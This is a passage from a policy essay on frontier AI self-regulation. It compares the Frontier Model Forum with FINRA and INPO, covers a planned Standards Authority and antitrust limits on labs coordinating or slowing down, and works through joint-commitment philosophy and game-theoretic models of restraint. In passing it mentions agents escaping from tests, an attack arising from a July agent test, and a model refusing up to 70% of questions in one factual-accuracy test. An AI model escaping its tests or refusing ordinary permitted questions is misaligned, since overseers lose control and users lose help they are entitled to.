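|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does exclusion threaten the business? | Yes, by law | Probably, through insurance | No | No |
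| Who checks members? | FINRA's staff | INPO's staff and experts from other companies | Members themselves | Mostly labs, with some outside evaluators |
| Which regulator stands behind the body? | SEC | NRC | None with a formal role in the programme | None, though the EU and some US states have their own rules |
| Do members compete for customers? | Yes | Much less than in most industries | Yes | Yes |
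| How many members? | About 3,200 | Every US nuclear operator | About 180 | Six in the Frontier Model Forum |

Rees thought that INPO benefited from having few members and little competition between them, but a small membership isn't essential to self-regulation. FINRA can supervise thousands of competing firms because the law makes expulsion so costly. Informal pressure might be enough in a small group, but AI companies, though few, compete more strongly than INPO's members.

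AI labs may be hostages of each other to some extent, since a disaster at one could easily lead to strict rules for all of them. Public Citizen and its allies, for example, sued several rival developers in a single complaint. But customers can switch from a disgraced lab to its competitors, whereas an accident at one nuclear plant brought little new business to the others. Labs also have no legal duty to pay for one another's accidents.

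A shared reputation can even encourage free riding. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that when a company fails to regulate itself, the harm often falls on the whole industry. INPO could respond with inspections and pressure on the company's board. The Frontier Model Forum looks more like early Responsible Care, and its public rules are weaker in one respect, because the chemical association had a stated policy of removing persistent offenders and the Forum has published no such policy.

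The case for copying the stronger bodies is still reasonable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that an organisation modelled on FINRA could help labs coordinate, and that the unsolved problems are no reason to delay. It also raises concerns about industry funding, comparing labs that pay their own evaluators with the companies that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. But FINRA and INPO are also funded by their members, so industry funding doesn't have to ruin a body that has real power over its members and a strong regulator behind it.

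An industry body would be a poor substitute for that regulator. Claims Journal reported that after BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the co-chairman of a presidential commission said an oil industry version of INPO would have to supplement strong federal regulation. King and Lenox likewise suspected that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders". Some labs now have such outsiders, but METR can't penalise Anthropic for what it finds. Under Illinois law, an auditor's findings could eventually help the state bring a case.

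AI inspectors would also have a harder job than inspectors in the other industries. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models and that a certificate may become outdated when a model changes. Test results could also help a hostile government, so inspectors might have to keep even more secret than INPO does. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether the inspections worked.

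King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law made factories report their emissions, including factories whose owners had never joined the programme. Researchers have nothing similar for AI. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what each company chose to publish. California's incident reports are anonymised, so nobody could use them to find out whether the Forum's members have fewer incidents than other labs.

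## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the limits of competition law

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI was apparently still a plan in early December 2026, and its name was tentative. The Information reported that the three companies behind it hoped to launch it by early 2027, but none of them is known to have announced a launch. Most of the public detail comes from unnamed people familiar with the planning, so the design may well change.

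The companies are copying FINRA, which works under a government agency. American courts have let supervised self-regulators make some rules that would otherwise break competition law, but three rivals that write rules on their own don't have that protection.

### From a proposed regulator to a private plan

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body. Others had already suggested FINRA as a model for AI oversight, but Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) predicted that his support would give the idea much more weight.

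Labs would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the authority would test them for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, it would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. A lab that refused could then lose access to the American market, much as a broker outside FINRA loses its business.

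Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan reports that it failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), the fullest account of the plan, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since the two executives may have persuaded officials not to support the order.

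The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that his company had been working with the other two for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. So the talks seem to have begun before Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his call for a slower pace on 12 September.

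Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind. He has said he will spend more time on policy, and he still calls for international standards (The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026)). But the plan that the three companies took forward lacks the strongest part of his proposal, making participation a condition of selling a model, because only a government could require that.

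### What the Authority would do

According to 李, the Authority would have four main tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
- accredit independent auditors and auditing organisations.

The third task could give auditors under the White House accord a firmer standard than each lab's own intentions for its controls. Accreditation might ease the expected shortage of qualified auditors in Illinois.

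The planners had not agreed whether the Authority should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members of the working group thought CAISI had too few resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add more tests to its programme. The planners had not settled how to divide the work or avoid duplicating it.

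The Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but its planners had also not decided who could join or on what terms. They did not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open models, but these developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

Leaving out developers of open models is risky because they cannot recall a model after release, so testing beforehand matters more than it does for closed models of the same ability. But if the Authority did cover these developers, three companies that mostly sell closed models would have written the rules for their open-model competitors.

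Stan found no account of the Authority's enforcement powers. The Authority could probably expel a member, refuse to accredit an auditor or publish a bad result, if its rules allowed. These penalties would hurt only if customers, insurers or governments took notice of them. The Authority could not lawfully order a non-member to stop selling a model.

The working group had also discussed people to run the Authority, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed Biden's science policy office; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, were possible scientific advisers. The planners had not approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

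The two scientists would bring expertise but also conflicts of interest. METR would presumably want accreditation from the body Barnes was advising, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Few people understand frontier testing, so such overlaps are hard to avoid, and the Authority would need rules on recusal.

### Would the founders favour themselves?

The best argument for the Authority is that labs now choose their own tests and thresholds, which makes their safety claims hard to compare. A shared method would let a customer or regulator see whether one lab had tested a model more thoroughly than another. It could also reassure reluctant labs that their rivals are being careful. Lehane pointed to airlines, which have long helped their competitors with safety.

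A private body could also start sooner than a public one. Congress had passed no general law on frontier models by late November, and the three companies employ many of the people who know how to test such models. If the body worked, legislators could later make membership compulsory, as they did for brokers.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said AI companies were "asking for barriers to entry" and compared their combined requests for regulation and an antitrust exemption to digging a moat. Some people in the industry share this worry, particularly on behalf of open-model developers, according to 李.

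Suppose that testing and auditing a model cost $5 million. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of its revenue, but a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%. A 30-day delay would also hurt a start-up more if it had only one product. The authority's founders could reduce the problem by exempting less capable models, which is one reason the definition of a frontier model matters.

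Another objection is that the founders might make the rules too easy. In *the path for federal frontier ai governance*, ARI, an American advocacy group, accepts that labs should contribute their expertise but says that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". It calls for mandatory standards that a government authority ultimately sets. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for another reason, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution.

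A rule could be too strict in one respect and too lax in another. For example, the Authority might demand paperwork that a start-up could not afford, yet set a danger threshold that none of the founders' models would reach. The critics' objections are therefore compatible, and making the rules stricter or looser overall would not satisfy them all.

The Council on Foreign Relations suggests splitting the work. One body would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without money from AI companies. The industry would pay for shared testing equipment, and evaluation would be separate from both. This would make it harder for a founder to influence a standard by threatening to withhold its fees. But it would not guarantee evaluators access to the models, since labs currently decide on access one release at a time. The Council also doubts that allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would readily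 let an industry-funded American body judge international standards.

### What rivals may promise one another

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, including bare agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, regardless of motive. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

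The European Union's main rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, forbids agreements that restrict competition by their object or their effect, and specifically includes agreements to limit technical development. An agreement can be exempt if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions and leaves substantial competition in place. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the rule up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

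The two systems lead to broadly similar answers for the promises that labs might make.

| Promise | Example | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| To share safety information | A lab warns its rivals about a jailbreak | Usually lawful if the lab leaves out prices, plans and release dates | Usually lawful on much the same condition |
| To adopt a common standard | Every lab uses the same test for help with biological weapons | Often lawful, but a court would look for unfair exclusion | Usually lawful if the process is open and companies may ignore the standard; otherwise it needs closer study |
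| To slow down together | No lab trains a larger model before July | Probably illegal, perhaps *per se* | Probably illegal unless it meets all four conditions |

### Sharing warnings

Sharing warnings is the easiest case. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies had in mind technical details, such as the signs of an attack and ways to stop it. The same reasoning should apply to most reports of jailbreaks, stolen weights or agents that escape from tests.

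The competition question becomes harder when a warning reveals what a company is about to sell. A lab could tell its competitors that models of a certain kind may be able to break into hospital networks, and give them a test for it. If the lab added that its own model would have this ability in March, competitors could use the date to plan their releases. A careful lab would therefore leave out the date and send the details to safety staff who have no role in product decisions.

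Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, and current and former antitrust officials have mostly agreed. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust work, invited labs with a particular concern to come and discuss it. Jonathan Kanter, who held the job under Biden, said competition law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products.

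This makes OpenAI's view plausible for the talks it described. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, those talks appeared to concern safety cooperation and not a broader agreement to slow development. The companies may still need a waiver for some of what Amodei has suggested.

### Agreeing on a standard

Rivals in many industries write technical standards together, and the law generally allows it because everyone benefits from compatible products, such as plugs that fit sockets. But established companies could use a safety standard to keep out newcomers.

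In 1982, the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which wrote the safety code for boilers, liable for the actions of a volunteer on one of its committees. The volunteer, who worked for an established manufacturer, had helped to arrange a letter suggesting that a competitor's safety device did not meet the code. The manufacturer's sales staff then used the letter against the competitor, Hydrolevel. The Authority would run a similar risk if an employee of one lab could influence a judgment about another lab's model.

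Exclusion also needs a fair procedure. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to an outside dealer without giving him a reason or a hearing. In 1975 the Court let the same exchange fix its members' commissions, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising them. Without similar supervision, the Authority would have to defend its rules under ordinary competition law.

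Under the EU's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard will normally raise no competition problem if anyone can take part in writing it, the process is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. The first version of the Authority might have trouble meeting the first condition if Meta and open-model developers had no say.

The third condition is harder to meet because the Authority's supporters want labs to follow its standards. A compulsory standard can still be legal, but the companies could no longer rely on these conditions to show that it was lawful. They would have to show that the whole arrangement did not harm competition or that its benefits justified the harm. This would be easier if each lab separately promised the public that it would follow the standard, but any lab could then withdraw on its own.

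### Agreeing to slow down

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed coordination in three steps, which the law firm Holland & Knight sets out in its analysis, *AI Pacing Agreements*. Labs would first admit embedded evaluators, which requires no agreement between competitors. Labs in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. Finally, democratic and authoritarian governments would agree on limits and inspect one another's compliance.

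The second step could be a set of checkpoints. If a model could break into software at a certain success rate, for instance, its developer would have to complete certain alignment checks before developing it further or releasing it. Labs could also agree to limit the computing power they use, how they structure training runs, or how much they use AI to build better AI. Amodei acknowledged that the law could stand in the way of some of the most useful kinds of coordination, and he suggested government mediation or waivers.

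A checkpoint and a shared ceiling on computing power carry different risks under competition law. A checkpoint delays a lab only until it has done the safety work, so a fast and careful lab can still get ahead, and the companies could argue that the checkpoint is a common standard. A shared ceiling restrains every lab equally, however safe its model is, and looks much more like an agreement to limit output. A court might reject this distinction, especially if the checks took a year or the founders could decide when a competitor had passed.

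A good motive probably would not make the ceiling lawful in the United States. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The labs could reply that the engineers' claim was speculative and that the Hugging Face attack actually happened, but they would still be asking a judge to decide how fast an industry should move.

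Holland & Knight point out that companies that jointly promise to slow down are in a much worse position under antitrust law than companies that invest jointly in safety research but each set their own timetables. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and limits damages if the companies have notified the government, but it would not make a plain agreement to hold back products lawful.

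In a 2021 case against carmakers, the European Commission distinguished between standardising a part and agreeing to hold back a technology. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission accepted some of the companies' other cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the tank that holds the cleaning fluid.

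Labs that agreed to slow down would have a better justification than the carmakers, who made their cars dirtier than they needed to be. The labs might argue under Article 101 that consumers would benefit from safer models. They would also have to show that no less restrictive measure would achieve this benefit, which would be difficult while each lab was free to pause alone.

A lab can lawfully pause on its own almost everywhere, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Rivals may also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, since American competition law generally protects joint petitions to the government. They would have to persuade legislators first, but if Congress set a limit, each lab would have to follow it and would need no agreement with the others.

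By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). This is compatible with what Lehane said about OpenAI in September, because companies may not need a waiver to discuss testing and incidents, even if they need one for a joint slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that legislators, regulators and some smaller technology companies feared even a limited waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

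### The Banks–Schiff bill

Congress has been considering a narrower exemption. The US Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is meant to settle how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. It would cover loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee (wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026)).

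Representative Latta, one of the exemption's backers in the House, sent the House Rules Committee an amendment that gives some idea of how far such language might reach. The amendment defines a security purpose as identifying, testing, preventing or mitigating certain risks, including AI that substantially helps someone develop a biological weapon. If an exemption used the same words, a lab might argue that a pause prevents a risk, but the bill's emphasis on sharing information makes that reading doubtful.

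In a statement released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI said that labs able to coordinate on threats without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". This is a good argument for the bill even if most sharing is already lawful, because nervous lawyers can stop an exchange that a court would have allowed. Google also supported the bill, saying in a statement from Senator Banks's office (2026) that the bill would help the industry collaborate on standards and benchmarks, so Google evidently hopes to use it for more than sharing warnings.

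The Justice Department has reportedly considered new guidance as an alternative. It could also review a specific plan and say whether it intended to challenge the plan. Either step would reassure the companies, but private plaintiffs and states could still sue, and a private plaintiff that wins an antitrust case can usually collect three times its losses. A statute could block such suits, but guidance is easier to correct if the companies abuse it, which may be why enforcers prefer it.

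Reports differ on whether Congress has added the bill to the annual defence bill. According to NDTV Profit, Bloomberg's source said on 15 September that it had. A day or so later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) described only an attempt to add it. These accounts could refer to different drafts, since the House and Senate write separate versions of the defence bill and then reconcile them.

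The final defence package had still not appeared on 4 December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that leaders had approved several chip export measures for inclusion. The article did not mention the exemption, so it was unclear whether the exemption had survived.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange technical details of cyberattacks, was also close to expiring. Congress had extended it only to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House version of the defence bill would renew it until 2035. If both measures failed, labs would have less legal protection for sharing warnings than when they began planning the Authority.

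Supporters could try again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that the new majority was eager to investigate technology companies but had not decided what to do about AI. The majority may be more willing than Trump to regulate the labs but less willing to exempt them from competition law.

### The contract to test each other's models

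OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly been negotiating a contract under which each would test the other's commercial models. This would not require a new body or an act of Congress. Neither company is known to have signed the contract, and the reason for the delay is unclear.

OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude in many of the tests. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers.

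The exchange was useful because each lab ran tests that the other had not designed its models to pass. It was also credible because both companies published findings that made their own products look worse in some respects. But it was a single exercise, and either company could have declined to repeat it. That same month, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, although Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

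A contract could turn that assurance into a right. But if Anthropic withdrew access after a bad result, a court might award OpenAI very little, because it is hard to value a safety test that never took place. A clause requiring public notice of any withdrawal might deter the companies more.

The two labs would have to settle difficult terms on the use of test data and the publication of results. A tester needs thousands of answers from a model, sometimes with its safeguards off, and a competitor could use those answers to train its own model. Each company would also want to check a damaging report before publication, but a right to block it would make the testing much less informative. Lawyers could easily disagree on both points, though there is no public evidence that these issues caused the delay.

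Testing a competitor's model that is already on the market carries little antitrust risk, because the tester learns mostly what any determined customer could find out. Testing unreleased models is riskier, because each company would learn what its rival was about to sell and perhaps when. Giving each company a right to delay the other's release would be riskier still. Elon Musk proposed in September that competing labs test one another's models before release (Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026)). His proposal would need an independent go-between or strict limits on who saw the results.

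A contract limited to commercial models carries less legal risk, but it would have excluded the model most involved in the July test that led to the Hugging Face attack. According to Holland & Knight, about 95% of the roughly 1,200 agents in that test were running an internal OpenAI research model. Anthropic could have examined only GPT-5.6 Sol, which the other 5% or so were running.

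## Whether members who are free to leave can be bound

A contract between OpenAI and Anthropic would give each company legal claims against the other. Most of the bodies and pledges that AI companies have joined give them no such claims, and a company can usually leave whenever it likes. It may still have reason to keep its word, either because it owes this to the other members or because it would lose too much by cheating.

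### What members owe one another

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in *Joint Commitment* (2015), starts with decisions that people make alone. If Sophia decides to have lunch at a cafe and absent-mindedly walks the other way, she has made a mistake by her own standards. But she can change her mind at any time, and then walking the other way is no longer a mistake. A lab's own safety framework is much like Sophia's plan. Anthropic, for example, could drop its promise to pause without asking anyone.

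People can also commit themselves together. Each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others, and everyone knows this. After that, none of them can normally cancel the commitment alone. Suppose Anna and Marco agree to wait together until Roberta arrives. If Marco starts to walk off, Anna has the standing to demand that he stay and to rebuke him if he goes. A passer-by who wants Marco to stay has no such standing. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, adds that each party needs the others' concurrence to leave a joint activity early.

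Anna's standing comes from the agreement itself, whether or not waiting was a good idea. But Gilbert separates having the standing to make a demand from being justified in making it. If Marco had to rush to hospital, Anna would still have the standing to insist but would be wrong to do so.

It is debatable whether the six companies behind the White House accord committed themselves jointly in this sense. Most of their promises concern each company's own controls and audits, so each company may have made its promises separately. The promise to meet regularly and set standards looks more like a joint commitment, since no company can hold the meetings alone. If the whole accord is a joint commitment, Google may demand that Meta hire the auditor it promised to hire. A member of the public could not make that demand on the same grounds, because the public was not a party.

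A review of Gilbert's *A Theory of Political Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that, for her, being a member of a group means being party to the joint commitment that founds it. The six companies could therefore be members of a group in her sense even though no organisation has admitted them.

A company may also have duties without having agreed to anything. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls developed the principle of fair play in the 1950s and 1960s. It applies to schemes that benefit everyone, work only if nearly everyone cooperates, and require each person to give something up. Under the principle, anyone who accepts the benefits of such a scheme owes the others a similar sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* points out that the idea is much older. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape from prison partly because he would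 be free-riding on citizens who obey the law.

A member of the Frontier Model Forum that used other labs' warnings to fix its models but never sent any of its own would be treating the others unfairly, even though the Forum has published no duty to share.

The principle is more controversial when it applies to companies that never joined. Robert Nozick objected that people can't create obligations for others just by giving them benefits they didn't ask for. *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice* describes a different view, on which everyone who receives a public good owes a contribution, almost regardless of what they do or believe. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from, such as clean air. If cautious labs make a disaster less likely, a reckless lab is safer too, so on this view it would owe them some caution in return.

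Both versions require the cooperating companies to give something up. If signatories have merely written down what they were already doing, an outsider has no sacrifice to match. The scheme also has to be reasonably just. A start-up might fairly say that it owed nothing to a standards body whose founders had designed the rules to keep start-ups out.

### A duty to comply and a duty to stay

One objection is that a company with a right to leave has promised to comply only until it changes its mind, and that nobody can complain when it leaves because everyone knew this when it signed.

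Gilbert leaves room for this objection by accepting that "special background understandings" may allow one party to cancel a joint commitment. The EU Code makes such an understanding explicit, as its signatories may withdraw at any time. The White House accord and the Paris declaration have no exit clause, so on her account a signatory would by default need the others' agreement to leave. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, observes that labs revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally. Companies that have watched one another do this may well share an unwritten understanding that anyone can leave.

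A right to leave only limits how long a member's duties last. Suppose a body requires a safety test before every release and lets members resign at any time. A lab that resigns before releasing an untested model has broken no duty of membership. But if it releases the model while still a member, it has broken its promise, and resigning after someone finds out doesn't undo that.

The freedom to leave may strengthen the duties of those who stay. Socrates argued that Athens let any citizen who disliked its laws take his property and go, so anyone who stayed had agreed to obey them. A lab that remains in an association it could easily leave has less excuse for ignoring the rules than a broker who has to belong to FINRA to earn a living.

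Some duties also outlast membership. A lab that learned about a competitor's security flaw through the Forum should keep it confidential after leaving. A lab's duty not to endanger people never depended on joining anything. Gilbert makes a similar distinction with the case of two people who can save someone from drowning only by working together. They may be morally required to do so, although neither has agreed to anything.

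A duty to remain a member needs clearer wording than a duty to comply during membership, such as a fixed term or a rule that the other members must consent to a withdrawal. The Forum's three-year funding commitment is one of the few examples in AI. For most AI bodies, the best reading is that members must comply while they belong and may leave if they do so openly.

### When holding back pays

A lab that secretly broke its promise would wrong the other members but might still profit. A simple game shows when it would profit. The numbers are only illustrative and don't measure anything about real companies.

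Two labs repeatedly choose whether to hold back or race. In each period, they receive these payoffs:

| | Payoff to each lab |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each |
| One races while the other holds back | 5 to the one that races, 0 to the other |
| Both race | 1 each |

If the labs played only once, each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. When they play repeatedly, each can hold back until the other cheats and then race forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

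Whether the threat works depends on how much the labs value future payoffs. A lab that gives the next period a weight of 0.8 values a payoff then at 80% of the same payoff now, and a payoff two periods away at 64%. A lab that urgently needs money, or doubts that the agreement will last, gives the future a low weight.

A lab that cheats gains 5 − 3 = 2 now and loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later period. If it weights each period at *w* times the one before, the later losses are worth 2*w*/(1 − *w*) today. They are at least as large as the gain if *w* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

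With a weight of 0.4, the later losses are worth only 1.33, so a lab would gain 0.67 by cheating. It would hold back if it also lost at least 0.67 immediately, for instance by forfeiting a bond (money it had deposited with someone else as a guarantee). A bond forfeited one period later would have to be 0.67/0.4 = 1.67 to have the same effect.

The labs must also notice the cheating. If they don't notice it for *k* periods, the cheater gets the extra 2 in each of them before the race begins. Holding back is then at least as good as cheating only if *w*ᵏ is at least 0.5. With a weight of 0.8, holding back forever is worth 15, which the table compares with the value of cheating.

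| Periods before anyone notices | *w*ᵏ | Value of cheating | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 9.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.64 | 12.2 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.51 | 14.8 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.41 | 16.8 | No |

In this game, leaving openly is much less attractive than cheating. If a lab announces one period ahead that it will start to race, the other can start at the same time. The departing lab then gets 1 per period and never collects the 5, so it would have done better to stay. A right to leave therefore doesn't have to end restraint, as long as the others hear about a departure before it happens.

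The game doesn't show how labs would come to trust each other. If each expects the other to race, both will race, however much weight they give to the future.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach similar conclusions with a more realistic model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the better of their AI models gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

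When the danger is low, the firms race and can't sustain a safe pace. When it is high, pacing is stable and racing regardless of what happens no longer is. In between, both outcomes are stable. In one example from this middle range, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down while its rival keeps racing. It would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits by slowing down for a while and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races, although both firms would prefer to slow down together.

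In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also hide new capabilities until they deploy them. In the middle range, the threat of a race can then keep both firms to a safe pace only if each sees the other's hidden progress soon enough. They suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay. METR's access at Anthropic is a step in that direction, but its job is to examine risks and safety practices, not to tell competitors how capable an unreleased model is. Competition law might also restrict such disclosure.

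### What the game leaves out

In the simple game, there is always another round. But if a few months' lead let one lab win the whole market, its competitors could not punish it, and even a very patient lab might cheat.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies three labs that compete for a prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. The prize tends to go to whoever is early, so a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. At first each lab spends half its computing power on making models more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The effects of restraint differ greatly according to who takes part:

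| | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab almost stops its research | 35% | 57% |
| A rule makes all three almost stop | 0.06%, like the first lab | 6% |

Gan concludes that one lab's restraint achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed "would not hold", because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

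The apparent contradiction with Fudenberg and Koh comes mostly from Gan's assumption that each lab chooses one level of research for the whole period, so labs can't respond when another lab breaks its word. Gan's result is therefore a better guide to a pledge with no penalty behind it, and Gan acknowledges that strategies that change over time could alter the outcome. The 75% comes from a scenario, not a measurement. If the initial probability were 25%, a common rule would cut it to about 4%, a large reduction but much smaller than the one in the scenario.

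The game also keeps the acceptable delay fixed, but it may shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. A country that secretly resumes later can advance faster than it could have at the start, leaving the other less time to respond. In the main example, voluntary cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures are also illustrative, and the model covers countries rather than labs. But an evaluator that checked on labs every three months could be quick enough early in a pause and too slow two years later.

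Non-members make restraint less valuable. Suppose a third lab stays outside the agreement and races, reducing the payoff from shared restraint from 3 to 2. If the other payoffs stayed the same, the members would need a weight of at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. Two labs with a weight of 0.6 could have kept the original agreement but not this one.

Finally, the labs may disagree about what counts as cheating, for example after an agent escapes from a test. Suppose a false alarm sets off a permanent race in one period out of ten, even when everyone is honest. The minimum weight then rises from 0.5 to about 0.56, and honest labs may still end up racing by mistake. The labs could choose a milder response, such as a fine or a short suspension, but it would deter less.

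*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) offers some support for targeted penalties. In its model of a short race, punishing everyone who takes risks can have bad results for society. In all the cases covered, results were good when developers could choose whether to pledge and only those who broke a pledge were punished, by their peers or by an institution. A scheme can therefore be voluntary to join and still penalise members, if somebody can recognise a breach and is allowed to punish it.

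### Voluntary programmes as clubs

A body can penalise members by withholding something they want instead of fining them. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, use this idea to explain why companies join voluntary environmental programmes. Some customers would like to reward cleaner companies but can't tell which ones they are. A programme can help by setting a standard and letting only members use its name.

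Economists call this kind of benefit a club good. One member's use of the name doesn't stop another from using it, but the programme can deny it to outsiders. In return, members do something costly that benefits the public, such as polluting less.

Safer AI would mostly be a public good, so a lab would still benefit from it after leaving a pledge. The Forum's warnings are closer to a club good, because the Forum could stop sending them to a former member. The White House accord offers fewer benefits that could be withheld. A company that stopped complying could keep much of the credit for having signed, at least until its noncompliance was discovered.

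Potoski and Prakash distinguish a club's standards from its "swords", the outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions used to catch and deter members that don't meet those standards. Responsible Care began with almost no swords, and the White House accord has only outside audits. This matters because a company first decides whether to join and then whether to comply, as Prakash and Potoski explain in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*. A well-known name may attract members, but monitoring is more likely to affect what they do after joining.

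Some evidence suggests that clubs can change behaviour. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash's study of about 3,700 American facilities, found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment, and outside auditors certify that companies meet it. But the law already required the facilities to comply, so the finding is weaker evidence that a club could make labs do something the law doesn't require, especially if it meant giving up a profitable model.

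Stricter standards also tend to attract fewer members, since some companies will decide that the benefits of joining don't justify complying. This would be a problem for a body of AI labs because one powerful lab outside it could undermine the restraint of its members. If the body weakened its rules until every lab joined, however, customers would learn very little from a lab's membership.

Penalties are the wrong remedy when a member wants to comply but doesn't know how. Potoski and Prakash say this is more common among small companies. A start-up that ran a poor test for biological risks might need help from an experienced evaluator more than a fine.

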